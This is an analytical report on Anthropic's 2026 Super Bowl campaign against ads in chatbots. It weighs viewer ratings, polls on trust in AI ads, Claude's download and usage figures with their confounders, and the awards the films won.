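The commercials were wrong about how the ads would be delivered, and most of their comedy depends on that delivery. None of the outside studies found a sales message inside an answer, and ChatGPT's ads are labeled. The closest match to the films is the neutral introduction that a model writes for each ad, since it puts AI-written words before a sales pitch, but it appears with the ad, below the answer. Altman has so far kept his word on delivery, the point that angered him most.

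Anthropic's prediction that advertising would expand has partly come true. OpenAI has quickly added countries, formats, kinds of targeting and places for ads. Much of this was bound to happen, since OpenAI had called the February launch a test and said from the start that it would develop new formats. The end of the exclusions for logged-out users and image generation, and the large number of ads beside healthcare questions, are better evidence for the prediction, because limits in these areas stood in the way of more revenue.

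Anthropic also predicted that boundaries would blur, but the boundary between ads and answers has not moved. OpenAI restated that boundary in August when it expanded across Europe. But it has also said that it will look for "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, and Awan expects the formats to become more native too. A native ad is one that resembles the material around it. In January, OpenAI had described an ad that users could question before buying, which would place a sponsored conversation inside the chatbot. Such an ad could keep its label and still resemble Anthropic's commercials much more than a card at the bottom of the screen does.

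There is even less evidence on whether ads will lead OpenAI to prolong conversations. At the Cannes advertising festival in June, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said consumers wanted usefulness and that the company would judge its ads by whether they helped people get things done, AdExchanger reported. OpenAI says its measures of trust have held up since the launch, but it has not published them. It also has not released figures on how long people with and without ads spend in ChatGPT, which would most directly test Anthropic's argument against separate ads.

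## Surveys of viewers and of chatbot users

Viewers gave Anthropic's in-game spot some of the lowest scores of any commercial in Super Bowl LX, although a panel of business students gave it an A. In a poll shortly before the game, most Americans said ads would make them trust AI search results less. Viewers could have agreed with the commercial's message and still disliked the commercial.

The ratings cover only the 30-second film about the six-pack. The main public ranking excludes anything broadcast before kick-off, so it has no score for the longer film about the man and his mother.

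### How viewers rated the in-game spot

USA Today's Ad Meter is the ranking the press quotes most. Registered panelists, about 190,000 in 2026, score each commercial from 1 to 5. According to USA TODAY Co.'s *Budweiser Wins USA TODAY’s 38th Annual Ad Meter Competition* (2026), they voted from February 4 to 9 and had to rate every eligible commercial shown between kick-off and the two-minute warning in the fourth quarter.

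More About Advertising's *The big winners in a below par Super Bowl ad fest* (2026) includes the full list of 54 commercials, in which Anthropic's spot averaged 2.45 and tied for 46th. Budweiser won with 4.00, and Coinbase came last with 2.06. The panel gave OpenAI's commercial nearly the same score as Anthropic's, 2.48. Anthropic's exact rank means little, since only 0.07 points separated the nine commercials from 41st to 49th place. But its spot was clearly below the middle of the list, where commercials scored about 2.77.

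Ad Meter's panel is very large, but its members volunteer, so they may not be representative of viewers. People willing to rate more than 50 commercials probably enjoy Super Bowl advertising more than most viewers do.

The polling company HarrisX (2026) used a better sample, a nationally representative group of 9,707 US adults, and showed each of them up to five randomly chosen commercials. More than 500 people rated each commercial on eight measures, including appeal, believability and clarity, which HarrisX combined into a score from 0 to 100. Anthropic's commercial ranked 67th of 70, and 42% of the people who rated it found it confusing.

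With about 500 respondents, the margin of error on that 42% is roughly four percentage points. HarrisX did not publish an average for all the commercials, so it is harder to tell how unusual the figure is. Zappi (2026), another testing company, reported confusion of 4% for the average Super Bowl commercial, but it counts confusion as one of several emotional reactions, so the two figures are probably not comparable.

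iSpot, which measures television advertising, surveyed 500 viewers. The spot's likeability fell in the bottom 3% of Super Bowl commercials from the past five years. Purchase intent, the share of viewers who say they are likely to buy or try the product, was 24% below the Super Bowl norm. If a typical commercial persuaded 50 viewers in 100, for example, this one would have persuaded 38. The most common reaction was "WTF", a label that iSpot uses for comments from viewers who are baffled or left with questions.

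These three companies used different samples and asked different questions, so it is unlikely that the low scores came from one unusual group of viewers. However, all three measured opinions of a commercial and did not track whether viewers tried Claude. They also surveyed the general public, which includes few of the people who choose software for companies. Those people matter most to Anthropic, and their opinions could be quite different.

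### Where the spot did well

Anthropic's commercial got its best rating from a panel at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, where more than 70 students evaluate every commercial during the game. Two marketing professors, Tim Calkins and Derek Rucker, guide them (Prakash and Dipasupil, *Super Bowl Ad Review*, 2026). The panel gave it and eight other commercials an A, CBS News reported, and gave OpenAI's a C.

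The students judged whether a commercial should work as marketing rather than whether people enjoy it. Budweiser and Lay's, the top two on Ad Meter, received only Bs. Kellogg School of Management's *2026 Kellogg Super Bowl Ad Review Results* (2026) praised Anthropic for showing a clear difference from its competitors, namely that "advertising is coming to some AI platforms, but not Claude".

That is almost the online tagline, but the line on television named no chatbot. The Kellogg reviewers had probably seen or read about the online films, and so understood the spot better than someone who first saw it during the game.

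Meltwater, a company that tracks social media, found that Anthropic's commercials attracted more positive sentiment than OpenAI's, according to Forrester. But PeakMetrics, another such company, found no such difference on X, where roughly 15% of mentions were positive and 3.5% negative for both brands, according to Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl*.

Pulsar's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) reported that the positive share of discussion about trust in Claude rose from 12.8% before the campaign to 45.5% after it. Of the people discussing Claude, 64.1% belonged to a technology and business audience, and Pulsar concluded that the campaign had not brought in new kinds of people. A ChatGPT outage and the release of a new Claude model came at about the same time, so the whole change can't be attributed to the films. People who post about AI companies are a poor substitute for a sample of viewers,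 though they may be closer to the people Anthropic wants as customers.

Two other rankings don't establish how viewers responded to Anthropic's commercials. System1, which tests commercials on consumers, published averages and a top ten but no separate score for Anthropic. DAIVID's ranking comes from software that predicts the emotions an ad will cause, based on people's past responses to other ads (ExchangeWire, 2026), not from a survey of people who watched the commercials.

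### Whether viewers lacked the background

The joke in the six-pack film depends on knowing that a company was about to put ads in its chatbot. OpenAI had announced its plan to do so only 23 days before the game, and few viewers had heard of Claude. PeakMetrics suggested that the spot resonated less widely than OpenAI's commercial because viewers needed to know about this plan.

The two taglines may have made this worse. Marketing Brew reported that the change of wording was intentional and that the second line was supposed to build on the first. Viewers who had missed the online release saw only the second line. The report also supports the view that Anthropic had planned a separate line for television before Altman complained.

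An earlier test had similar results. In 2025, iSpot showed Americans aged 16 to 49 the 30-second version of "Problems", the main film of Anthropic's "Keep Thinking" campaign. The film was earnest and didn't attack a competitor, but "WTF" was again among the top reactions. One young woman didn't realize it was advertising AI until the company's name appeared at the end.

Only 46% of viewers remembered the brand, compared with a norm of 62%. About 14% said they didn't recognize the name or logo, twice the usual share. The 30-second version generally worked for people who described themselves as early or average adopters of technology. It confused the least technical viewers, who responded better to the 90-second version. Familiarity and more time to explain both seem to have helped, but the in-game spot was short and its brand was less familiar than most.

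The earlier commercial nevertheless did about as well as other software commercials at making people consider the brand, with 46% saying they were more likely to do so. The in-game commercial scored 24% below iSpot's norm for Super Bowl commercials, many of which are for beer and snacks that viewers already buy. Because the comparison groups differ, it is unclear whether the comic in-game commercial was less persuasive than the earnest earlier one.

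Unfamiliarity can't fully explain Anthropic's score, because OpenAI is far better known and its commercial scored only 0.03 points higher on Ad Meter. That comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI was advertising Codex, a coding tool that most viewers have no use for. Comparing the scores of viewers who had and hadn't heard of Claude would test the effect of unfamiliarity directly, but none of the companies published such a comparison.

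### Whether the discomfort was intended

Famous Campaigns called the result "intentionally uncomfortable" on February 5, before any ratings came out, so this explanation is not just an after-the-fact excuse. It also matches Mother's stated plan for the films.

A commercial that works by making viewers uncomfortable would presumably do badly on System1's Star Rating, and on any question about how much viewers liked it. System1 records viewers' emotions as they watch, including happiness, fear, disgust and contempt, and converts them into a rating from 1.0 to 5.9. Happiness raises the rating most, according to System1's *America's Favorite Super Bowl LX Ads*.

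But intended discomfort explains dislike much better than it explains confusion, because a viewer who felt uneasy for the reason Mother had in mind would have understood what the spot was about. Some of the "WTF" reactions may have come from people who got the joke and were responding to a trainer selling insoles. That explanation is less convincing for HarrisX's result that 42% found the commercial confusing.

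Unease about ads in other chatbots does not fully excuse the low purchase intent, because it should have made Claude more attractive, at least to viewers who understood that Claude was the alternative. Mother had relied on "Keep Thinking" to introduce Claude, though, so it may not have expected this commercial to win customers.

### Whether viewers were tired of AI

AI commercials did badly as a group. They made up 18% of the commercials and averaged 2.1 stars, compared with 2.7 for the whole broadcast, according to System1's *Did AI Kill the Super Bowl Star?* (2026). Five of the bottom seven commercials in the HarrisX ranking were about AI. Rucker told Marketing Brew that when companies in one category buy many commercials, viewers get tired of hearing about that category, which usually hurts several of those companies.

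The results for individual companies were much more varied.

| Commercial | Ad Meter score | Ad Meter rank, of 54 | HarrisX rank, of 70 | Kellogg School of Management grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, lost pets | 3.33 | 10th (tied) | 2nd | B |
| Amazon, Alexa+ | 3.33 | 10th (tied) | Outside the top 10 | C |
| Google, Gemini | 2.94 | 23rd (tied) | 4th | A |
| Meta, Oakley glasses (two parts) | 2.49 and 2.45 | 44th and 46th (tied) | Outside the top 10 | B |
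| OpenAI, Codex | 2.48 | 45th | 64th or lower | C |
| Anthropic, six-pack | 2.45 | 46th (tied) | 67th | A |
| Salesforce, MrBeast's vault | 2.32 | 51st | 64th or lower | D |

Viewers evidently liked some commercials about AI. Ring's showed neighbors' cameras finding lost pets, and Google's showed a mother using Gemini to help her son with moving to a new house. HarrisX concluded that the successful commercials showed how AI helps people, while the unsuccessful ones focused on the technology.

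The first half of that conclusion fits Anthropic's spot, in which nobody gets any help from Claude, but the second half doesn't, because the spot shows no technology. System1 likewise blamed the way companies made their AI commercials, not the subject. It calculated that about a quarter of viewers couldn't correctly name the brand behind the AI newcomers' commercials, which contained an average of only four brand cues, such as a logo or a distinctive color. System1 sells advice on this problem, but Zappi also found that brand recall for Super Bowl commercials had fallen from 70% in 2025 to 66%.

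Google and Amazon, which owns Ring, are household names and competent storytellers, so these results can't separate the benefit of a good story from that of a famous brand. Viewers' lack of background is the best supported of the proposed explanations because it accounts for both the confusion and the Kellogg panel's very different verdict. The ads' deliberate discomfort probably lowered the likeability score further. Weariness with AI may have lowered all these companies' scores, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic finished more than 60 places below Google in the HarrisX ranking.

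### What people say about ads in chatbots

The most quoted poll predates the commercials. Ipsos surveyed 1,085 US adults online on January 27 and 28, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, according to EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust* (2026). In the survey, 63% agreed that ads would make them trust AI search results less. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that 27% agreed strongly, 36% agreed somewhat, and 24% disagreed.

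Questions of this kind can inflate agreement, because some people tend to agree with any statement they are given. That tendency can't explain the whole result, since only 36% of the same people agreed that ads would simplify shopping.

A bigger difficulty is that respondents may have misunderstood OpenAI's plans. Ipsos framed the questions around those plans, and its *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* described them as "putting paid placement in the ChatGPT responses". That sounds like ads blended into the answers, whereas OpenAI had promised to keep them separate. If respondents had blended ads in mind, the 63% figure is weaker evidence of how they viewed what OpenAI actually planned.

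People may also be poor at predicting how ads will affect their trust, since unlabelled ads made the stronger model seem more credible in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

Forrester polled 409 users of AI search tools and chatbots in the United States, Britain and Canada from February 6 to 9. Of these, 83% said they would keep using free versions that carried ads, and 6% said they would switch to a paid version. The respondents belonged to Forrester's own online community, and Forrester did not weight the results to match the population, so the percentages are rough.

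The Forrester and Ipsos results are compatible, since people often use services they don't fully trust. Forrester's result suggests that worry about ads would not cause a mass departure from ChatGPT, but a small one could still matter to Anthropic. Under EMARKETER's forecast for 2026, Claude's weekly US audience would grow by more than half if one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly US users moved to Claude and none of them already used it.

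Other surveys also found few people willing to pay. Johnson (2026), in *I’m one of America’s top pollsters and I’ve got a warning*, reported that 8% of US adults would pay monthly for AI without ads, while 40% chose a free version with them. YouGov found that 21% of British users of generative AI preferred paying to seeing ads, while 66% were open to ads. YouGov asked people who already used these tools, which probably partly explains why more of them were willing to pay.

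Johnson, who runs the polling company Outward Intelligence, didn't give the sample size of his survey. In it, 41% called AI ads intrusive, 26% found them helpful and 33% said it depended on how personalized they were. He added the first and last groups together and concluded that over two-thirds of the answers depended on how companies deliver ads, not on whether ads exist. But only the 33% said their opinion depended on the kind of ad, and the people who called AI ads intrusive may object to all of them.

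### Opinion after ChatGPT's ads began

Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) presents two newer surveys. Eyeo, the company behind the Adblock Plus software, paid for both and has an interest in the results. In the larger one, the Harris Poll asked 2,066 US adults between May 19 and 21 about chatbots using their conversations to target ads. Of these, 44% were very or extremely concerned and 28% were somewhat concerned, which gives the publicized total of 72%. Concern was nearly as common among people who don't block ads (70%) as among those who do (77%).

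Ipsos asked about a different worry. This one concerns how a company chooses ads, so it applies to the separate ads that ChatGPT carries as well as to the blended ones in the films. Because the questions differ, the two polls can't show whether opinion hardened after the ads arrived.

In June, eyeo also had the survey company Pollfish ask 150 US adults to describe in their own words how they react to ads in AI assistants. About 17% expressed annoyance or called the ads intrusive, and 9% mentioned getting a free service in exchange. Only 7%, or about ten people, brought up trust in the answers. The sample is very small, but the contrast with Ipsos's 63% suggests that many people accept the argument about trust when they hear it but don't think of it themselves.

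Another 14% were resigned, with comments such as "It was only a matter of time". This modestly supports Mother's claim that people saw such ads as inevitable, though the ads had already appeared by June.

No published survey covered the same people's views of both the commercial and the issue, so it is unknown how many people shared the films' worry but disliked the spot. A large number would not be surprising. Pollsters state the worry in one sentence, while viewers of the spot had to infer it from a conversation about pull-ups. Some viewers also distrust AI in general. One man in iSpot's 2025 test liked the message of "Problems" until it implied that AI was the answer. Someone like him could agree that ads would make chatbots worse without liking Claude any better.

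EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%* used the Ipsos poll to explain why Claude gained users after the game, arguing that Claude's ad-free promise matched what consumers wanted. The poll makes that explanation plausible, but Ipsos asked about trust, not about switching chatbots, and finished polling a week before Anthropic released the commercials.

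## Claude's downloads and use after the game

Viewers rated Anthropic's in-game spot poorly, but more people searched for Claude, downloaded it and used it after the game. Published estimates range from 6.5% more website visits to 3.6 times as many app downloads, largely because they cover different places and dates. Anthropic also had other news in February, and only one of the measures registers changes quickly enough to separate the effect of the spots from the effect of that news.

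### Searches in the minutes after each spot

That measure comes from EDO, which tracks what people do online when a commercial airs. For *Ai.com, Universal Pictures, and Lay’s Win Most Engaging Super Bowl LX Ads* (2026), EDO measured the extra searches and website visits each brand received immediately after its commercial and compared them with the response to the median in-game spot. The six-pack film came 12th and the pregame film about the man and his mother came 13th, according to EMARKETER's *AI services beat beer and auto brands in Super Bowl engagement* (2026). The only AI commercial that did better was ai.com's, which came first overall with 9.1 times the median response.

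The tenth-placed commercial, for the weight-loss drug Wegovy, drew 3.7 times the median response, so Claude's two spots fell between the median and 3.7 times the median. The pregame spot's result is perhaps more impressive because its audience was presumably smaller, though the spot was also twice as long.

EDO's ranking was very different from the viewers' ratings. Salesforce's commercial came 51st of 54 on Ad Meter but 14th with EDO. Google's commercial for Gemini, which HarrisX's respondents put fourth, is missing from EMARKETER's list of the AI commercials that beat the median. One likely reason is that people rarely need to look up a product they already know. Few viewers knew Claude, and some of those who found the spot confusing may have searched for an explanation. EDO's chief executive says that "opinions don't matter, outcomes do", but a search is a fairly weak outcome, because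 it shows curiosity and many of the people who searched may never have used Claude.

### The first three days

The most quoted figures come from the French bank BNP Paribas and were reported by CNBC. Visits to Claude's site rose 6.5% after the game. Claude's daily active users rose 11%, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad*.

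Claude had the largest percentage gain of the three, but it started from the smallest base. ChatGPT's 2.7% gain was probably larger in number of people, a possibility raised by a Slashdot commenter. In EMARKETER's forecast of weekly use in the United States, 2.7% of ChatGPT's audience is over a third more people than 11% of Claude's. The real difference was probably wider, because the forecast covers all of 2026 and Claude's audience was smaller in February.

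Neither EMARKETER nor Slashdot gives the days that BNP Paribas compared. The days matter because many people use Claude for work, so usage would normally be higher on the Monday after the game than on the weekend before it, even without a commercial. The small gains for ChatGPT and Gemini suggest that this weekly pattern doesn't explain all of Claude's 11% gain, unless a much larger share of Claude's users use it for work.

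The company Appfigures estimated that Claude averaged 49,200 downloads a day in the United States from Sunday, February 8, to Tuesday, February 10, up from 37,400 a day over the previous three days, according to ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT*. The three-day total rose 32%, from about 112,000 to about 148,000.

ContentGrip adds that Claude climbed from 41st to 7th in Apple's US App Store. A 32% rise seems small for a climb of 34 places, and the two figures may not cover the same days. Anthropic released the films online four days before the game, and *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts Claude 42nd before that release. If that is right, the online release probably accounts for part of the climb.

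### How 32% became 3.6 times

Ten days later, Appfigures published a much larger increase from its own data. In *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, Ariel (2026) wrote that daily downloads had risen from 62,000 to 225,000, "a 3.6x spike triggered by a single darkly comedic spot". Both figures can be correct because they measure different things.

| Dates | Place | Estimated downloads a day |
|---|---|---|
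| Mid-January | Worldwide | 63,000 |
| Early February, after the online release | Worldwide | 116,000 |
| February 5–7 | United States | 37,400 |
| February 8 | Worldwide | Over 170,000 |
| February 8–10 | United States | 49,200 |
| February 17 | Worldwide | 225,000 |

Ariel's totals must be worldwide, since the same post lists 56 million ChatGPT downloads in January. The wider region explains the larger numbers, but the larger percentage comes from the dates compared. The 32% figure compares three days with the three immediately before them, when the films were already online and people were talking about them. The 3.6-fold rise compares the best day with a quiet period before the campaign.

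Claude's worldwide daily downloads rose by about 162,000 between mid-January and February 17. About a third of that increase came before game day, another third came on game day, February 8, and the last third came over the next nine days, so it is a mistake to credit the whole increase to one commercial. The commercial may not explain even the game-day third, because the broadcast began in the evening in the United States, when most of February 8 was over.

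Ariel's longer comparison rules out a general rush to AI apps as the sole explanation for Claude's growth. Between January 12–18 and the week that began on game day, Claude's downloads rose 211%, while ChatGPT's fell 2%, Gemini's 12%, Grok's 15% and Perplexity's 18%. Ariel concluded that "the Super Bowl effect was entirely Claude's", but the comparison can't distinguish the Super Bowl's effect from that of anything else that affected only Claude.

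### What an extra download cost

A 30-second spot cost about $8 million, according to Marketing Dive. Appfigures' U.S. estimates imply 11,800 extra downloads a day, or about 35,400 over the three days. That works out to about $226 per extra download, which seems very high for a free app.

The result depends heavily on the dates chosen. The table shows the result with an earlier baseline and a longer window, and with a higher price.

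| Comparison | Extra US downloads | Each, at $8 million | Each, at $24 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days, against February 5–7 | 35,400 | $226 | $678 |
| 3 days, against mid-January | 87,000 | $92 | $277 |
| 30 days, against February 5–7 | 354,000 | $23 | $68 |
| 30 days, against mid-January | 867,000 | $9 | $28 |

Only the first row uses Appfigures' American estimates directly. The mid-January rows assume that American downloads grew as fast as worldwide ones in early February, which puts the January level at about 20,300 a day. The 30-day rows assume that the daily gain lasted a month, which is a guess. Worldwide downloads were still above 200,000 a day, though, when Ariel wrote on February 20.

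The $24 million is the rough price of both spots that Axios listed, at the in-game rate and without production.

Even a cost per download based on the right dates and the right price would not show whether Anthropic spent the money well, because a download has no fixed value. If one in ten of these people took out a $20 monthly subscription, Anthropic would need more than nine years of fees from each subscriber to recover the cost of the airtime at $226 a download, but less than five months at $9. Ariel estimated that Claude earned $4.21 per download in January, but that figure doesn't measure what a new user was worth, because it divides the month's revenue, much of it presumably from existing subscribers, by the month's new downloads.

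Download counts also leave out the customers who matter most to Anthropic, businesses, which don't need the phone app. Anthropic's 300,000 business customers brought in about 80% of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $12,000 each on average. At that rate, about 650 new business customers would bring in $8 million in a year, before costs. Nobody has published evidence that the spots won any.

Comparing the in-game spot's price with Anthropic's size doesn't help much in judging whether it was worth buying, because a small expense can still be a bad one. The spot cost less than 0.2% of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic lost about $1.67 billion that quarter before interest and other items, according to figures Rijo compiled. The spot made little difference to that loss.

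### What else happened in February

The commercials went online on February 4, and Altman attacked them the same day. Ariel dates the first jump in downloads to this period, when Anthropic was promoting the commercials on social media. Altman's post probably helped by giving reporters a quarrel to write about. The campaign caused this part of the increase, but Anthropic could have gotten most of it without buying airtime, though fewer people might have cared about the commercials if they had not been due to air during the Super Bowl.

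Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, on February 5. ContentGrip mentions the release but still calls the ads "the tipping point", without offering evidence that separates their effect from that of the new model. The baseline for the 32% figure begins on the release day, which partly controls for the model's effect. The control is incomplete because people may take several days to hear about a new model and try it.

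OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, the day after the game. The ads might have annoyed some users into trying Claude, and would have reminded others of Anthropic's commercials. ChatGPT's daily users rose slightly after the game, so there was no sign of a mass departure. But ChatGPT was so much larger than Claude that even a few in every thousand of its users switching would have noticeably increased Claude's use.

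On February 11, Anthropic gave its free users features previously limited to subscribers. This was too late to affect downloads from Sunday to Tuesday, but it was six days before the peak. A Slashdot commenter pointed to another possible cause, OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o on February 13. Some users had become attached to that older model. Either change could have contributed to the last third of the increase, which Ariel attributed to word of mouth and press coverage.

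The month's biggest event was a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, unrelated to advertising. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. The government ended its contract with Anthropic on Friday, February 27, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later. Some ChatGPT users called for a boycott, and on Saturday Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

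The commercials may have helped here indirectly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Claude had stayed in the App Store's top ten since they came out, so it had only a few places left to climb, and more of the people leaving ChatGPT would have heard of it. But no figure that includes the end of February can be treated as an effect of the game. By March 2, for example, Claude's free active users had increased by more than 60% since the start of the year and its daily sign-ups had quadrupled, but that period also included the release of Opus 4.6 and the boycott.

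### How to isolate the spots

The simplest test of the commercials' effect would use minute-by-minute traffic to Claude's website. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, did this for advertisers in the 2024 Super Bowl. It plotted game-day traffic against the average between noon and 3 p.m., and TurboTax's pregame commercials showed up as small spikes. Anthropic aired two spots at different times, so Claude's traffic should have jumped within a minute or two of each. Neither a model released on Thursday nor a ChatGPT test that began on Monday could produce that pattern.

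EDO's index works on the same principle, so it is the best published evidence that the commercials themselves had an effect. But it covers only the moments after each one aired, so it leaves out anyone who downloaded Claude on Monday after a colleague described the commercial. It also includes people who looked at Claude once and never returned.

Comparing downloads across countries would test the longer effect. The new model was available to Claude's users everywhere, and anyone could watch the commercials online, but NBC broadcast them to an American audience. If downloads rose by 32% in the United States and by, say, 20% in Britain over the same days, the 12-point difference would be a fair estimate of what the broadcast added. The comparison would have to cover a short period, because ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States the day after the game.

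Appfigures' estimates give some reason to doubt that the commercials were the main cause of the rise in Claude's downloads. Worldwide downloads rose by at least 47%, from about 116,000 a day in early February to over 170,000 on game day. Downloads in the United States rose by 32%, although growth should have been fastest there if they were. The comparison is rough because the worldwide figure is for one Sunday and the American figure is a three-day average. Daily figures for each country from Appfigures could settle the question.

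Anthropic has better data than any of these companies. It could have asked new users where they heard of Claude, or compared how long people who joined on the night of the game kept using it with how long others did, but it has not published any such findings.

### Claude's use from March onward

The best survey of Claude's American audience began too late to measure the game's effect. In it, the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked representative samples of US adults which AI services they had used in the past week.

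| Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Used Claude in the past week | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3–5 | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4% to 3.6% |
| March 13–15 | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7% to 5.2% |
| April 3–5 | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4% to 5.4% |

Claude was the only service with a statistically significant upward trend, and it was barely significant (p = 0.0448 in a one-sided test for increases). It would not have been significant if Epoch AI had given all ten services equal priority from the start and corrected for testing ten at once. All three rounds took place after the Pentagon dispute, and the increase came in the two weeks after it, so the dispute is a more likely cause than a commercial from early February.

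The survey also suggests that Altman may well have been right about Texas. Claude's 3% share in early March is close to the share that EMARKETER's forecast implies for ChatGPT's users in Texas alone, and Claude's share was probably lower when Altman posted, before most of the rise in its downloads.

Comscore, which measures online audiences, counted 22 million desktop conversations with Claude in March, compared with 244 million for ChatGPT. TV Technology's *Comscore’s New AI Intelligence Report Shows Massive Growth for Claude* (2026) reported that Claude's total had grown 1,858% since October 2025. The percentage is so large because Claude started from only about 1.1 million. Those months included the game, the new model and the Pentagon dispute, and more companies were adopting Claude that winter.

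The 6.5% rise in visits to Claude's site in the week of the game was small compared with the fourfold rise between January and April. The site had 203 million visits worldwide in January, 824 million in April, and between 947 million and 969 million in each month from May to August, according to estimates by the analytics company Similarweb that Rijo (2026) examined in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* reports that Claude's share of visits to AI chatbot sites rose from 2.2% to 6.02% in one month that spring.

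Rijo's headline figure, that only 0.46% of the traffic was paid, shows that Anthropic bought few clicks, but it doesn't measure the effect of its television commercials. Similarweb would normally count a visit as paid when somebody clicks on an online ad. A viewer who saw the commercial and typed in Claude's address would count as direct traffic, which made up 73.6% of visits.

Similarweb found that 45% of new users were still visiting Claude's site six months later, up from 25%. AppMagic, another app analytics company, estimated that revenue from Claude's mobile apps rose from $7.5 million in January to $97.2 million in July, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026). For every dollar people spent in ChatGPT's apps, they spent about 3 cents in Claude's in January and 31 cents in July. Claude's apps had 16.6 million downloads in July, or about 535,000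 a day, more than twice the February peak that Appfigures reported.

After the flat summer, visits to Claude's website rose again in October, by 23.8% to 1.253 billion. ChatGPT had about 6 billion and Gemini 2.64 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Claude 10月网站访问量12.53亿次创历史新高，超过OpenAI ChatGPT和谷歌Gemini* (2026). These figures count visits rather than people and exclude the apps. Companies also used Claude more. Similarweb tracks visits to the page where employees sign in through their employer, and Voronoi's *Anthropic Claude Corporate Logins Up Another 14% in October* (2026) reported that these rose 14.1% that month. The game had taken place eight months earlier, so the commercials are unlikely to explain either increase.

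Brand preference changed much less than traffic. YouGov (2026) asks US adults who have used generative AI in the past 30 days which tool they prefer, and it compared the February and July answers.

| AI tool | Change in preference, February to July |
|---|---|
| Gemini | +6.8 points |
| Copilot | +3.0 points |
| Claude | +0.8 points |
| ChatGPT | −5.9 points |

Over the six months, 6.1% preferred Claude and 33.7% preferred ChatGPT. Among knowledge workers, such as programmers, lawyers and accountants, 7.1% preferred Claude, compared with 1.9% of frontline workers, such as drivers and cashiers. About 59% of the AI users in the survey had heard of Claude. The difference between this figure and the 17% awareness that Mother gave for the period before the game can't be read as growth, because YouGov surveyed only people who already use AI.

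The 0.8-point gain doesn't measure the campaign's immediate effect either, because the commercials came out on February 4 and most of YouGov's February answers came from people who could already have seen them. Any sudden gain would already be in the starting figure. The comparison can test whether people who turned away from ChatGPT in the months after it introduced ads moved to Claude, which had promised to have none. Most apparently did not. Copilot, which had carried ads for longer than ChatGPT, gained almost four times as much as Claude. Gemini gained the most, and The Decoder attributes its growth in traffic to Google's promotion of it on Android phones.

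## What juries, marketing scholars and critics said

Advertising professionals liked the commercials far more than viewers did. The six-pack spot finished near the bottom of Ad Meter, but on the night of the game it won an industry prize for the most creative Super Bowl commercial. In June, it shared the top film award at Cannes Lions, the best-known international advertising festival. Marketing scholars mostly admired the strategy, though several critics thought it was unfair or unwise.

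### The prizes

Since 2015, the Clio Awards have given the Super Clio each year to a single commercial aired during the game (Clio Awards, 2026). This year's jury had 22 members, mostly creative chiefs from agencies and marketing chiefs from large brands. The organizers praised the six-pack film's timely topic, pacing and quick humor. They also said it "touted its product benefits", although the commercial never shows the product.

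The other two commercials on the shortlist were Xfinity's, by Goodby Silverstein & Partners, and Levi's, by the Los Angeles office of TBWA\Chiat\Day, according to Gianatasio. Both agencies had a creative chief on the jury and Mother had nobody, so favoritism is unlikely to explain the result.

The campaign did a little less well at the main Clio Awards, where it won Silvers for film and copywriting. D&AD, a British organization that honors design and advertising, gave it two Yellow Pencils, two Graphite and one Wood, in descending order of rank. The One Club's *The One Show* (2026) lists Gold Pencils for the film series and for its use of humor, and a Silver for direction.

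It also won Best in Show at the International ANDY Awards. The organizers saw a common thread in the year's best work: campaigns "use the platform to question the platform", according to Branding in Asia's *2026 ANDY Awards Winners Announced; Ogilvy Bangkok Wins Best of Region Asia* (2026).

The campaign won its biggest prize on June 26, when the Cannes jury chose the two broadcast films from 1,469 entries for the Film Grand Prix. shots' *Cannes Lions 2026* (2026) reported that a third film from the campaign won one of the eight Gold Lions. Engage's *Cannes Lions 2026* (2026) treated it as an amusing coincidence that OpenAI was at the same festival, presenting its advertising business there for the first time.

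In Cannes Lions' *Final winners announced for Glass* (2026), jury president Pelle Sjoenell explained the decision by saying that a challenger had used the market leader's own announcement against it, "like corporate aikido". The comparison to aikido, a martial art in which the defender redirects an attacker's force, fits because the films would have made little sense if OpenAI had not just announced its ads. Sjoenell also praised the films' nerve and craft, and told *shots* that the humor had "nuance and detail".

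Sjoenell added that the campaign had "reshuffled the perceptions" in the AI race, but the evidence for this claim is weaker. Pulsar scored online discussion of Claude and ChatGPT at close to 50 for positivity before the campaign, and Claude led by 18 points afterward. Like Pulsar's trust figures, this score is weakened by a narrow audience and a ChatGPT outage.

### Why juries and viewers disagreed

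Two jurors praised Anthropic for departing from the usual Super Bowl commercial, though for nearly contradictory reasons. Marques Gartrell of the agency Wieden+Kennedy told Creative Salon that many Super Bowl advertisers were creative merely to be disruptive, while Anthropic had built its joke on what made its product different. Omid Amidi of McKinney liked the spot because it "isn't selling a product but selling an idea". Jurors compare commercials with one another, so they value such a departure more than people watching at a party do.

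Some juries also saw different material from Ad Meter's panelists. Mother entered all four films for the Clio film award, in a category for films of 31 to 60 seconds, and supplied a written explanation of how the industry was turning to advertising. The panelists rated a 30-second cut of one film, without an explanation. Viewers probably struggled mainly because they lacked background, so this difference could account for much of the gap. The Super Clio was for the commercial as aired, so the difference doesn't explain that award, although people in advertising had probably followed the quarrel that week.

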